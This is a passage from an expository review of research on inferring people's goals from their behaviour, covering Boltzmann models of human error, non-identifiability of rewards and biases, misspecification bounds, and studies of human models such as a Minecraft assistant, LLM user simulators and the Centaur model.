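An observer who knew about the short-sightedness would compare the bench with an option worth nothing, since the worker ignores the canteen. At β = 2 the likelihoods are then 0.88 and 0.998, and the false hypothesis rises only to 53 per cent. Random errors tend to average out over many choices, but the short-sighted worker's errors are all in the same direction, so more data make the first observer more confident in the wrong answer.

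### Goals and flaws in planning

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the observer cannot learn about the worker's short-sightedness from behaviour alone. The paper describes a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. Even an observer who knows the person's policy perfectly must find the right pair among all those with p(R) equal to that policy.

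Every reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed that if the observer can't rule out any reward function, then whatever a helpful machine does, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

A planner like that looks contrived, and the usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the thing. They then give three pairs that fit any policy:

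- a planner that follows the observed policy regardless, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the signs of those rewards reversed

A short program can compute the policy from any pair that fits it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. These three pairs need only a few instructions beyond the policy, so they are close to the simplest possible. Any sensible pair (p, R) also has an opposite pair (−p, −R) of about the same length, in which the person wants the reverse and is correspondingly bad at getting it. For example, if the sensible pair describes a worker who wants rest but plans badly, the opposite pair describes one who wants exhaustion and plans even worse.

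Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a sensible pair is much more complex than these, though they call this a conjecture. A sensible pair would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People in different cultures disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person may judge differently on different occasions. Nobody has yet found a simple procedure for extracting people's goals from their behaviour.

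One reply is that the conjecture compares the wrong things, because the human policy is itself complicated and the shortest program for it might work through the person's real goals and biases. The three odd pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. The argument may also prove too much. A physicist could describe the universe with empty laws and a list of everything that ever happens, or add two minus signs that cancel out to a good theory, but we don't usually conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

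But a machine that helps the worker would do opposite things under R and −R, whereas two physical theories that differ only by cancelling signs make the same predictions. A sensible pair also implies, for every state, how far the person falls short of the best action. For each of the three odd pairs, this shortfall is the same in every state, so a sensible pair contains extra information unless some simple rule derives it from the policy. Whether such a rule exists is an open question. If each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its probability, a ten-bit difference would favour the shorter pair by 1,024 to 1, but the theorem doesn't establish which of (p, R) and (−p, −R) is shorter.

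A program that only forecasts the worker's breaks doesn't need to identify the right pair, because every pair that fits the policy gives the same forecast. To help the worker, it needs extra assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely attribute goals and mistakes to each other, and often agree, so people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and suggest looking for a minimal set.

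### Known and unknown biases

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studies how much harm a designer does by making a wrong assumption about people's errors. It uses simulated people because nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true one. It represents each bias as a change to one part of the Bellman equation. For instance, a short-sighted planner counts only the next few rewards, and an optimist exaggerates the probability of good outcomes.

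Their main test used 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The observer saw up to 30 steps, applied Bayes' rule exactly, and was scored by the logarithmic loss on the probability it gave the true reward. An observer that knew the exact bias could learn more from a biased person than from a perfect planner, for every type of bias except one modelled on prospect theory, in which people weigh losses and gains differently. Chan and colleagues compared the best setting of each bias, so the result doesn't show that biases usually help.

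They found the same effect in a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, where an observer who had learned nothing would score log 4, or 1.386. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four reward functions, so the observer learned almost nothing and scored 1.383. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the observer scored 0.690, about the same as narrowing four candidates down to two. This driver left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which told the observer something about the reward.

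Behaviour is informative about rewards only if different rewards lead to different behaviour. A perfect optimiser who always goes to the canteen reveals that the canteen is better, but not by how much. A worker with a Boltzmann policy and β = 1 goes there 88 per cent of the time, and an observer who knows β can work out from this frequency that the difference in reward is 2. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases an observer can infer the reward completely from a Boltzmann policy but learn nothing about it from a perfect optimiser's policy.

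The observer did much worse when it wrongly assumed a Boltzmann policy with β = 10. For some biases, it would have done better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its prior probabilities. In one grid, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward because a larger one was too far away to consider, and the observer concluded that the small reward was nearly as good as the larger one.

Rough knowledge of the bias often prevented most of this harm. In many cases, an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed a Boltzmann policy. So did an observer that thought the person discounted later rewards too steeply when they actually planned a fixed number of steps ahead, or the other way round.

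### Overestimating β

A designer who doesn't know the type of bias can still adjust β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) compared a fixed β of 1 with a value fitted to each simulated person. They fitted β by giving the person four known reward functions to pursue and collecting five responses for each. They then collected five responses about an unknown reward function and measured how much reward a robot would lose by acting on its best estimate of that function.

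When the simulated people really followed Boltzmann policies, the fitted value did about as well as the true one. The fixed value did much worse with people who made many errors, but only slightly worse with people who made fewer than it assumed. Overestimating β therefore did more harm than underestimating it. The bench example shows the same asymmetry in the logarithmic loss for the true hypothesis, which is 0.69 before the worker chooses.

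| Worker's choice | Loss with β = 0.2 | Loss with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Canteen | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Bench | 0.91 | 4.02 |

Compared with the confident observer, the cautious one loses about 0.5 if the worker chooses well and gains about 3.1 if the worker chooses badly. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

They also argue that with a perfect chooser the true reward always has the highest likelihood, whatever β the observer assumes. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. The omission makes no difference in the bench example, where both hypotheses have the same denominator, but in other cases a reward function that exaggerates the gap between the options can have a higher likelihood than the true one.

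A low β makes the observer's conclusion easier to correct, although the bench choice alone favours the false hypothesis at both values. Suppose the worker then says that the canteen is better, and that people who believe this are four times as likely to say it as people who don't. With β = 0.2, the odds for the false hypothesis fall from 1.5:1 to about 0.4:1, so the observer then favours the true hypothesis. With β = 2, they fall from 55:1 to 14:1, so the observer still favours the false one.

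Ghosal and colleagues then gave the simulated people biases from the study by Chan and colleagues. Fitting β reduced the losses for people who were short-sighted or who cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with optimists, partly because the best β for an optimist varied a lot between reward functions, so a value fitted on the known rewards was wrong for the unknown one. Even where fitting helped, an observer who knew the actual bias often did much better.

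In the bench example, fitting β would protect the observer by making it ignore the worker's choices. If we tell the worker that the canteen is worth 3 and they still always choose the bench, the best-fitting non-negative β is 0. The observer then learns nothing from later choices, which is better than learning the wrong thing but discards any information those choices do contain.

A small study with seven people gave similar results. Each person provided five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. For each reward function, the program fitted β to the responses for the other four. Demonstrations were hard to give because the controls were slippery, and fitting β improved what the program learned from them. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β was especially helpful when the program could choose which kind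 of response to request, because the fitted values indicated which kind was more reliable.

### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors would mislead an observer even with unlimited data. They use two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward. The stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

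Two versions of the Boltzmann policy are treated separately. In the first, the person calculates Q-values as if they will act optimally at every later step. In the second, the person calculates them with the soft Bellman equation.

| Observer's model | Finds the best policies if | Ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimisation | The model is exactly right | Never guaranteed |
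| Boltzmann, ordinary Q-values | The best actions are the most probable and no action has probability zero | The person has such a policy, with any β |
| Boltzmann, soft Bellman equation | No simple condition known | The person has such a policy, with any β |

The condition in the second row holds for many kinds of error. For example, the ε-greedy worker is most likely to turn right, and is equally likely to wait or turn left. An observer who assumes ordinary Boltzmann errors correctly infers that turning right is best, but wrongly concludes that waiting and turning left are equally good. The condition fails for the worker on the bench, whose most probable choice is the worse one.

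The soft Bellman equation has no such simple guarantee, because its bonus for having more choices later can make a worse action the most probable. In the earlier example, splitting an aisle into three lanes raises the probability of entering the aisle without making it a better route.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the soft version. Its result for β matches the table, since a wrong value only rescales the inferred reward. The paper also covers people who are slightly mistaken about the goal of a task, and shows that with enough data the learned reward works about as well in new surroundings as the person's own mistaken goal would. It excludes people whose behaviour is fully deterministic, because the method relies on randomness in that behaviour to identify the reward.

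None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about what actions lead to. Suppose a worker discounts rewards by a factor of γ = 0.7 per step and the canteen is four steps further away than the bench. The worker values the canteen at 3 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.72, less than the bench, and so usually chooses the bench. An observer who assumes no discounting (γ = 1) infers that the bench has the higher reward. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, since researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily.

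Under the theorem, however, an inferred reward is wrong if its best policies differ at all from those of the true reward, even if the difference barely reduces the true reward earned. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct results, but they don't prove it.

### When small errors stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) examines how wrong the inferred reward can be when the model of the person is only slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how much the cross-entropy rises when we predict the person with the model instead of their true policy.

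Their first result is discouraging because it shows that, when actions vary continuously, a person's policy can have an arbitrarily small divergence from the model while the inferred reward is far from the true one. For any model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person like this for whom the squared error in the reward's parameters exceeds half of the largest possible value. The observed actions are also the ones this person is most likely to take.

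In the example, an action is a number between 0 and 1. The person's policy matches the assumed model except under some extreme rewards, when actions in a tiny interval around the observed one become about a billion times as likely. The interval can be so narrow that the true and assumed policies remain almost identical overall. But the observed action falls inside it, so an observer using the true model would infer an extreme reward, but one using the assumed model would not.

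Real people are unlikely to have errors placed so precisely around the actions someone happened to record. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition called strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the reward's parameters change, by at least some amount c > 0. Roughly, an action that has become less likely as a parameter rises can't become more likely again as it rises further. They then prove that

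average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence of the model

Halving the model's divergence halves this limit. The condition fails in some simple navigation problems and for the worker on the bench. The worker's choice doesn't depend on the value of the canteen, so there is no curvature and the theorem gives no limit.

Hong and colleagues also show that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the assumed discount factor, and that the same holds for errors in the beliefs the person is assumed to have about what actions lead to. This supports Skalse and Abate's expectation, but the bounds can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of up to 3, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, the bound is 60. An observer who gave each action probability ½ would never have a divergence above 0.69.

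The experiments give better evidence that small errors in the model of the human lead to small errors in the inferred reward. This held in three grids where simulated people discounted later rewards too much or underestimated the chance of slipping in the wrong direction. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player must land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways.

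The researchers trained a policy to imitate these flights and gradually moved the observer's model from near-perfect play towards that policy. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the model changed, with no sign that a small modelling error could cause a large mistake. However, the imitation policy pooled the flights of all ten people, which blurred their individual habits, and the unknown reward had only one parameter.

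### Putting the randomness over whole policies

The model that Laidlaw and Dragan used for the commuter with a habit allows for errors that persist. It applies the Boltzmann formula to complete policies instead of single actions:

p(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π. This Boltzmann policy distribution models a person as drawing one policy at the start and keeping it, including its mistakes.

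Repeated mistakes then count for less as evidence about the goal. With independent errors and β = 2, ten visits to the bench make the odds for the false hypothesis more than 10¹⁷ to 1. If the model instead assumes that the worker always goes to the same place, we can set β so that the first visit gives the same odds as it did with independent errors, about 55 to 1. The next nine visits then add no evidence, because the first already showed where the worker always goes. The observer is still wrong, but further evidence can now correct it.

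There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan used a neural network that takes the current state and a set of random numbers. Each set of numbers produces a different policy. They trained the network to produce policies that earn high rewards but differ from one another. They then trained a second network on simulated play to predict the player's next action from everything the player had done so far.

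They tested the predictions on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup, in three kitchen layouts. An ordinary Boltzmann policy and a policy trained for optimal play both predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The new model did almost as well as one trained on other people's games, although it had no human data beforehand and each game lasted less than three minutes. In one layout, a player kept making the same poor move in the same situation. The new model learned to predict it, while the Boltzmann policy kept predicting a better move.

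Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners for the game using each model, and tested them with a program that imitates human players. Partners trained with the new model did better than those trained with the ordinary Boltzmann policy in all three layouts. Letting a partner remember the other player's earlier actions made little difference, although this should have been the main advantage. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with memory may be harder to train.

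The reward was known in all of these tests. Laidlaw and Dragan expect the model to improve reward inference too, but left that to later work. They also claim that if the ordinary Boltzmann policy can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the reward from behaviour. This claim is too strong, because Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that a model can poorly predict how often errors occur and still find the best policy, provided the best actions are the most common.

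### Gathering evidence about the errors

Some errors disappear with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer watching someone who is still learning to act well. They assume either that the learner's average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, or that the learner's behaviour approaches a Boltzmann policy. Under each assumption, they prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that no guarantee is possible for others. Neither assumption covers the worker on the bench, who never improves.

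Another approach is to learn about errors from tasks with known goals. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) collect examples of behaviour paired with the true reward, and train a neural network to predict the reward directly from the behaviour. This doesn't require a model of how people plan. They prove that, with enough examples, the network does as well as an observer who knows exactly how behaviour depends on reward. It came close to the highest possible score on an earlier benchmark of biased behaviour, and it learned simulated robot-arm tasks even from very poor demonstrations.

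This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the known rewards supply the information that behaviour lacks. But someone has to know the true rewards in the training examples, which is easy for moving a robot arm and much harder for what people want from their lives. The guarantee also requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the examples, so a network trained on rested workers might infer the wrong goals for tired ones.

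An observer can also intervene. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who chooses repeatedly between options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. The observer sees the choices but not the results. Suppose the person sometimes misperceives results, noticing 90 per cent of successes and mistaking 20 per cent of failures for successes. An option that succeeds half the time then seems to succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55. An unbiased person whose option really succeeds 55 per cent of the time would make the same choices with the same probabilities, so the observer could not tell the two people apart by watching for longer.

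Confirmation bias is easier to detect. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the more confident people with this bias are in an option, the more likely they are to dismiss its failures, so they may stay with a worse option forever. An observer can test for the bias by making the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person eventually gives up on it, but a biased person who was confident enough at the start does not. Biechy and colleagues calculate how many failures are enough to detect the bias with any desired accuracy. They leave open whether an observer could detect it without intervening.

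The test works because the observer assumes that the person cares only about success. Someone who likes the option for its own sake would also keep choosing it, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the observer could not tell this preference from a bias, no matter how many forced failures they saw.

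## Which models predict real people

To forecast what a person will do next, a program needs a policy, but it doesn't have to determine what the person really wants. A designer can assume a reward and compute a policy that earns it, such as a Boltzmann policy. Or the designer can record people and train a neural network to predict each action from the state in which the person took it, a method called imitation learning or behaviour cloning. Training lowers the network's cross-entropy on the recordings and requires no assumption about reward, but the network may predict badly in states that nobody recorded. The designer can also combine the two methods, using the recordings to identify likely actions and the reward to choose among them.

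Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, compared all three approaches on the same people.

### Eight models of a Minecraft player

The study uses a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The grid is 11 by 10 by 10 cells, and each cell holds air or one of nine kinds of block. At each step, a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which gives more than 20,000 possible actions, though only a small share are valid at any moment. An action earns 1 if it brings the grid closer to a target house and −1 if it takes the grid further away. Only the person can see the target, which appears as a transparent blueprint, while a machine helper builds alongside. This makes the task an assistance game, in which a human and a machine share a reward that only the human knows at the start.

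Five people built houses in 18 recorded sessions. In half of the sessions they worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped them. Laidlaw and colleagues then tested eight models of the person:

- Two reward-based models learned to build houses by trial and error, without any human data. One used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a bonus for randomness that makes the result approximate a Boltzmann policy. The other used AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with search.
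- Three imitation models learned from the solo sessions, the assisted sessions or both.
- Three combined models added search to each of the imitation models, using a method called piKL.

The table shows each model's cross-entropy on the recorded actions and how much of a house it completed when building alone.

| Model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with helper | House built in 5 minutes | House built in 20 minutes |
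|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Imitation, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Imitation, both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, solo sessions | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| piKL, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
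| People | – | – | 42% | 95% |

A cross-entropy of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the person's actual next action a probability of e^−1.89, or about 15 per cent. For the PPO model, that probability was about 1 in 200,000, which is worse than guessing uniformly among 20,000 actions, valid or not.

The reward-based models also built much faster than people, finishing nearly the whole house in the time people took to build 42 per cent of it. A builder can lay most blocks in almost any order, and a model trained for efficiency may put nearly all of its probability on an order the person doesn't follow. A larger bonus for randomness, equivalent to a lower β, would have spread the probability more widely, so the score of 12.23 is stronger evidence against this PPO model than against Boltzmann policies in general.

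### Why the best predictor built too slowly

The imitation model trained on all the sessions predicted people's next actions best, but it built only 71 per cent of the house in 20 minutes, while the subjects built 95 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. When we measure cross-entropy, the model predicts each action from the state the person actually reached, so a bad prediction affects only one step. When the model builds on its own, a bad action changes the next state. After a few such actions, the model may reach a state unlike any in the recordings, where its predictions are even worse.

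Suppose a warehouse worker always follows the same route, and an imitation model gives each correct step a probability of 0.98. Its cross-entropy is only 0.02 nats per step. But if the model walks 100 steps on its own, the probability that it never leaves the route is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. Once it leaves, it may not find its way back, because the recordings of the worker contain no examples of what to do off the route.

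A model trained to imitate people can also play better than they do. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), Jacob, Wu and colleagues discuss Maia, a set of neural networks that imitate chess players of different ratings. The versions that imitate weaker players seem to beat those players if they mostly choose the most probable move, because averaging removes each person's peculiar mistakes. At higher ratings the pattern reverses, and the strongest version plays well below the level of the people it imitates, except in very fast games where nobody has time to think ahead.

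So a designer has to decide what the model is for. A cart that waits for a worker to take one more step needs a model with low cross-entropy. Training an assistant on thousands of simulated building sessions requires a model that behaves plausibly for a whole session.

### What memory adds

The best imitation model used a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. Without this memory, its cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.13 when people built alone, and from 1.99 to 2.12 when they had a helper. The increase of 0.24 for people building alone means that memory made each action about 27 per cent more probable on average. Over 100 actions, the model with memory would give the full sequence more than ten billion times the probability that the model without it would.

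Laidlaw and colleagues give two reasons why memory helps a network predict people. A person's behaviour depends on more than the present state, and a network with memory can also act as a mixture of policies. If the player has been slow and clumsy for the last minute, the network can shift its predictions towards those for a beginner. One of the five subjects had never played Minecraft, so they probably differed widely in skill.

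The version without a recurrent network still had some memory, because it received the person's previous action as an input. Removing that input from the full model raised the cross-entropy to 2.40, a larger increase than removing the recurrent network caused. Much of the useful history therefore seems to be very recent, perhaps because someone who has just placed a block tends to place another beside it. The recurrent network hardly affected how well the model built, since the version without it still completed 70 per cent of the house.

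### Search anchored to an imitation model

The piKL method, which Jacob and colleagues introduced, begins with an imitation policy τ and looks ahead from the current state to see where different actions lead. At each simulated state, the search tries the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × τ(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried action a in that state, and N(s) is the total for all actions. Early on, the search tries the actions that people often take, but it moves to others if those turn out badly. When the search ends, each action's probability is its share of the tries. The resulting policy is close to the imitation policy when c is very large, and close to always taking the best action when c is very small. This is nearly the anchored form of the Boltzmann policy, with the imitation model in place of habit.

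In chess and Go, the search improved both prediction and play. For chess players rated around 1900, the imitation model's most probable move matched the person's move 53.2 per cent of the time, and search raised this to 54.3 per cent. For players rated around 1100 the gain was only 0.2 percentage points, which fits Jacob and colleagues' suggestion that stronger players plan more deeply. In Go, accuracy on professional games rose from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent. These gains are small, but with some of the settings that improved prediction, the model with search also won more than 90 per cent of its games against the imitation model alone.

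In Minecraft, search improved the building but made predictions slightly worse. Laidlaw and colleagues tried three values of c with the model trained on all the sessions:

| Value of c | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with helper | House built in 10 minutes | House built in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.28 | 2.61 | 82% | 92% |
| 30 | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| 50 | 1.91 | 2.08 | 65% | 88% |
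| Imitation only | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| People | – | – | 80% | 95% |

They chose 30 because it kept cross-entropy fairly low and came close to people's building speed, so the match in speed is partly a result of tuning. The match is still some evidence for the model, because a single value brought it close to the subjects at 3, 5, 10 and 20 minutes.

Search reduced accuracy more when the person had a helper, raising the cross-entropy by 0.21, compared with 0.09 when there was no helper. One likely reason is that the search planned as if the other player would do nothing, which is wrong whenever there is a helper.

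The search also brought back the problem of zero probabilities, because it gives no probability to actions it never tries. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this with a formula that approximates the result of an unlimited search and gives every action some probability.

A designer can also vary the strength of the anchor to represent differences between people. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) models players of different skill by sampling this strength from a probability distribution. All the simulated players are anchored to the same imitation policy, which keeps them close to human conventions, but some depart from it more than others to pursue reward.

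### An assistant for real people

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a separate assistant with each of the eight models, which the assistant used as a fixed stand-in for the person when planning. They then paired every assistant with every model. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall. Those trained with the reward-based models did worst, because they expected a partner who builds with perfect efficiency and were poorly prepared for one who doesn't.

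Next, 16 people tried the assistant trained with the piKL model based on all the sessions. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with this assistant, with a baseline assistant, and with an expert human player. The order of the conditions varied so that practice would not favour any of them. The baseline was a network trained on 10,000 simulated building sessions, then fine-tuned to imitate the human helper from the recordings.

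On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the piKL-trained assistant an average helpfulness rating of 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the baseline and 4.0 for the human expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the piKL-trained assistant than alone. Several were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. For example, if someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the others.

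These ratings show that a model based on 18 sessions with five people was good enough to train a useful assistant for other people. They don't show that piKL was better for this purpose than plain imitation, because no participant tried an assistant that had learned by planning against any of the other seven models. The baseline's simulated sessions came from an imitation model, but the baseline also learned by copying what it saw instead of by planning, so the gap between 3.1 and 1.7 doesn't measure the effect of the human model alone.

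### Language models as simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, isolated that effect by changing only the simulated person. They modelled someone chatting with an AI assistant, where each action is a message. Researchers usually simulate such a person by telling a language model to play a user with a certain aim, which requires no human data. Suh and colleagues compared this with a language model fine-tuned on the users' messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

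They trained copies of one small assistant, each with a different simulated user. Other language models graded the conversations, and the assistants learned to earn higher grades. They then tested the assistants on WildBench, 1,024 real conversations for which the assistant writes the next reply. They also asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing with two assistants at once and choose the better reply at each turn. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one.

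| Simulated user during training | Wins on WildBench | Wins with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing throughout | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing after a real first message | 59.9% | – |
| Role-playing with a persona, such as an impatient user | 61.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned on real users, 7 billion parameters | 67.9% | – |
| Fine-tuned on real users, 14 billion parameters | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Fine-tuned on real users, 32 billion parameters | 75.0% | – |

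Training an assistant against the role-playing model made no detectable difference to how it performed with real people. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with the role-player 57.3 per cent of the time. Larger and newer role-playing models did not help significantly either. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently but no more like the people who use chatbots.

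They attribute the failure to too little randomness. A role-playing model is cooperative and well organised, so its next message is nearly predictable. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An assistant trained with the role-player scored 88.5 out of 100 when talking to that role-player, but 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 with the role-player and 82.5 with the fine-tuned simulator, so learning from a less predictable user did not make it worse with an easy one.

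The larger fine-tuned simulators also predicted real users' messages better, so here the better predictors produced better assistants. That was not true of the best predictor in Minecraft. This may be because the simulated conversations ended after at most five exchanges, which left little time for errors to accumulate, whereas a Minecraft session could last 1,500 steps.

The gains were largest for open-ended work such as creative writing, and there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends mostly on solving the problem. The assistants had at most three billion parameters, so the size of the effect for much stronger assistants is unknown.

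Another approach gives the simulated user a changing inner state. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to update a record of the user's goals, mood and trust in the assistant, and generates each message from that record. A teacher model that can see the record writes helpful replies, and an assistant that can't see it learns to imitate them. This improved several language models on tests of personalisation, with gains of 27 to 41 percentage points in following a user's preferences. The gains are only weak evidence that people's goals and moods change as the simulator assumes, because the designers invented the inner states rather than measuring them in people, and training on unrealistic conversations can still improve an assistant.

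### Too rational and too uniform

A language model trained on a great deal of text about people might still mispredict their choices. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict choices between gambles, such as a guaranteed $5 or a 50% chance of $12. The second option is worth $6 on average, but many people would take the $5. The researchers used 9,831 problems for which they knew what share of people had chosen each option.

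When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble worth more on average. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people did.

Reasoning also made the models' policies deterministic in effect, as they gave the same answer every time when the team repeated a sample of 1,000 problems. It made Llama-3-70B better at picking the more popular gamble but worse at estimating how popular it was. The model's correlation with people's choices rose from 0.53 to 0.62, while its mean squared error rose from 0.11 to 0.16. A model would get an error of 0.16 if it predicted that everyone would choose a gamble that 60 per cent of people choose.

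People also assume that others choose more rationally than they do. In a second test, the models and human participants inferred someone's preferences from that person's choices, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated with the human ones at 0.97. Both were close to what one would infer by assuming that the person chose rationally. A simulated person can therefore seem realistic to us even when real people behave differently.

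These models date from 2024, and more capable models can behave differently. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran experiments from psychology and economics on several families of language models, and found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences. On tasks about beliefs, such as estimating probabilities, these models often gave the rational answer where people would be biased. Telling a model to decide rationally reduced its biases. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews studies of language models in economic games and finds that their average behaviour often resembles people's, but more capable models play more deterministically.

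Averages can also hide how little simulated people vary. *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that language models tend to give similar answers whatever persona they are told to adopt. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that groups of language models cooperated more and were more alike than groups of people. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) reviews large replication studies that found a strong match between simulated and real experimental effects, as well as other studies that found too little variation between simulated people and wrong effect sizes. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) also cites work in which simulations got the direction of an effect right but its strength wrong.

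Too little variety among simulated people is a serious flaw when a program will watch the same person repeatedly. An assistant trained with simulated workers who all choose which way to turn at a junction by tossing a coin would never learn that a real worker's first turn is evidence about the next.

### Centaur

Another way to correct a language model's assumptions about people is to train it on their recorded choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, and wrote them out as text. They then fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. The resulting model, Centaur, is an imitation model with memory, but it covers many tasks.

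On participants it had not seen, Centaur's average cross-entropy was 0.44. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and models psychologists designed for each task scored 0.56. In other words, Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of 64 per cent, against 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

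Centaur also predicted choices in some experiments outside its training data. It was trained on a task about spaceships looking for treasure, and when another study used the same task with magic carpets, it scored 0.51 against 0.61 for the specialised model (lower is better). On a choice between three options instead of two, it scored 0.42 against 0.98. This is some evidence that an imitation model can work in new circumstances if its training data are varied enough.

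Centaur had an advantage in this comparison because it could adjust to each new participant using their earlier choices, while the specialised models used settings fitted to other people. Psychologists usually fit a model separately to each participant, using some of that person's choices to predict the rest.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, argue that Centaur predicts people much better than it simulates them. They use a task in which one option is rewarded 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these probabilities swap after 50 trials. Suppose a participant chooses the first option 55 times and then the second 45 times. A model that repeats the previous choice with probability 0.99 has a cross-entropy of 0.06 on this record, because it gives a low probability to only one choice, the switch. When the model makes its own choices,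 it switches at random about once in 100 trials, regardless of the rewards.

When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur make its own choices in this task, it adapted only weakly to the swap. Some runs never changed option, and others looked random. Llama without the extra training predicted choices less well but adapted more convincingly. However, the comparison was with a simple learning model, not human participants. Centaur did worse than a specialised model on a card-sorting test, both at predicting people and at behaving like them, but that test was not in its training data.

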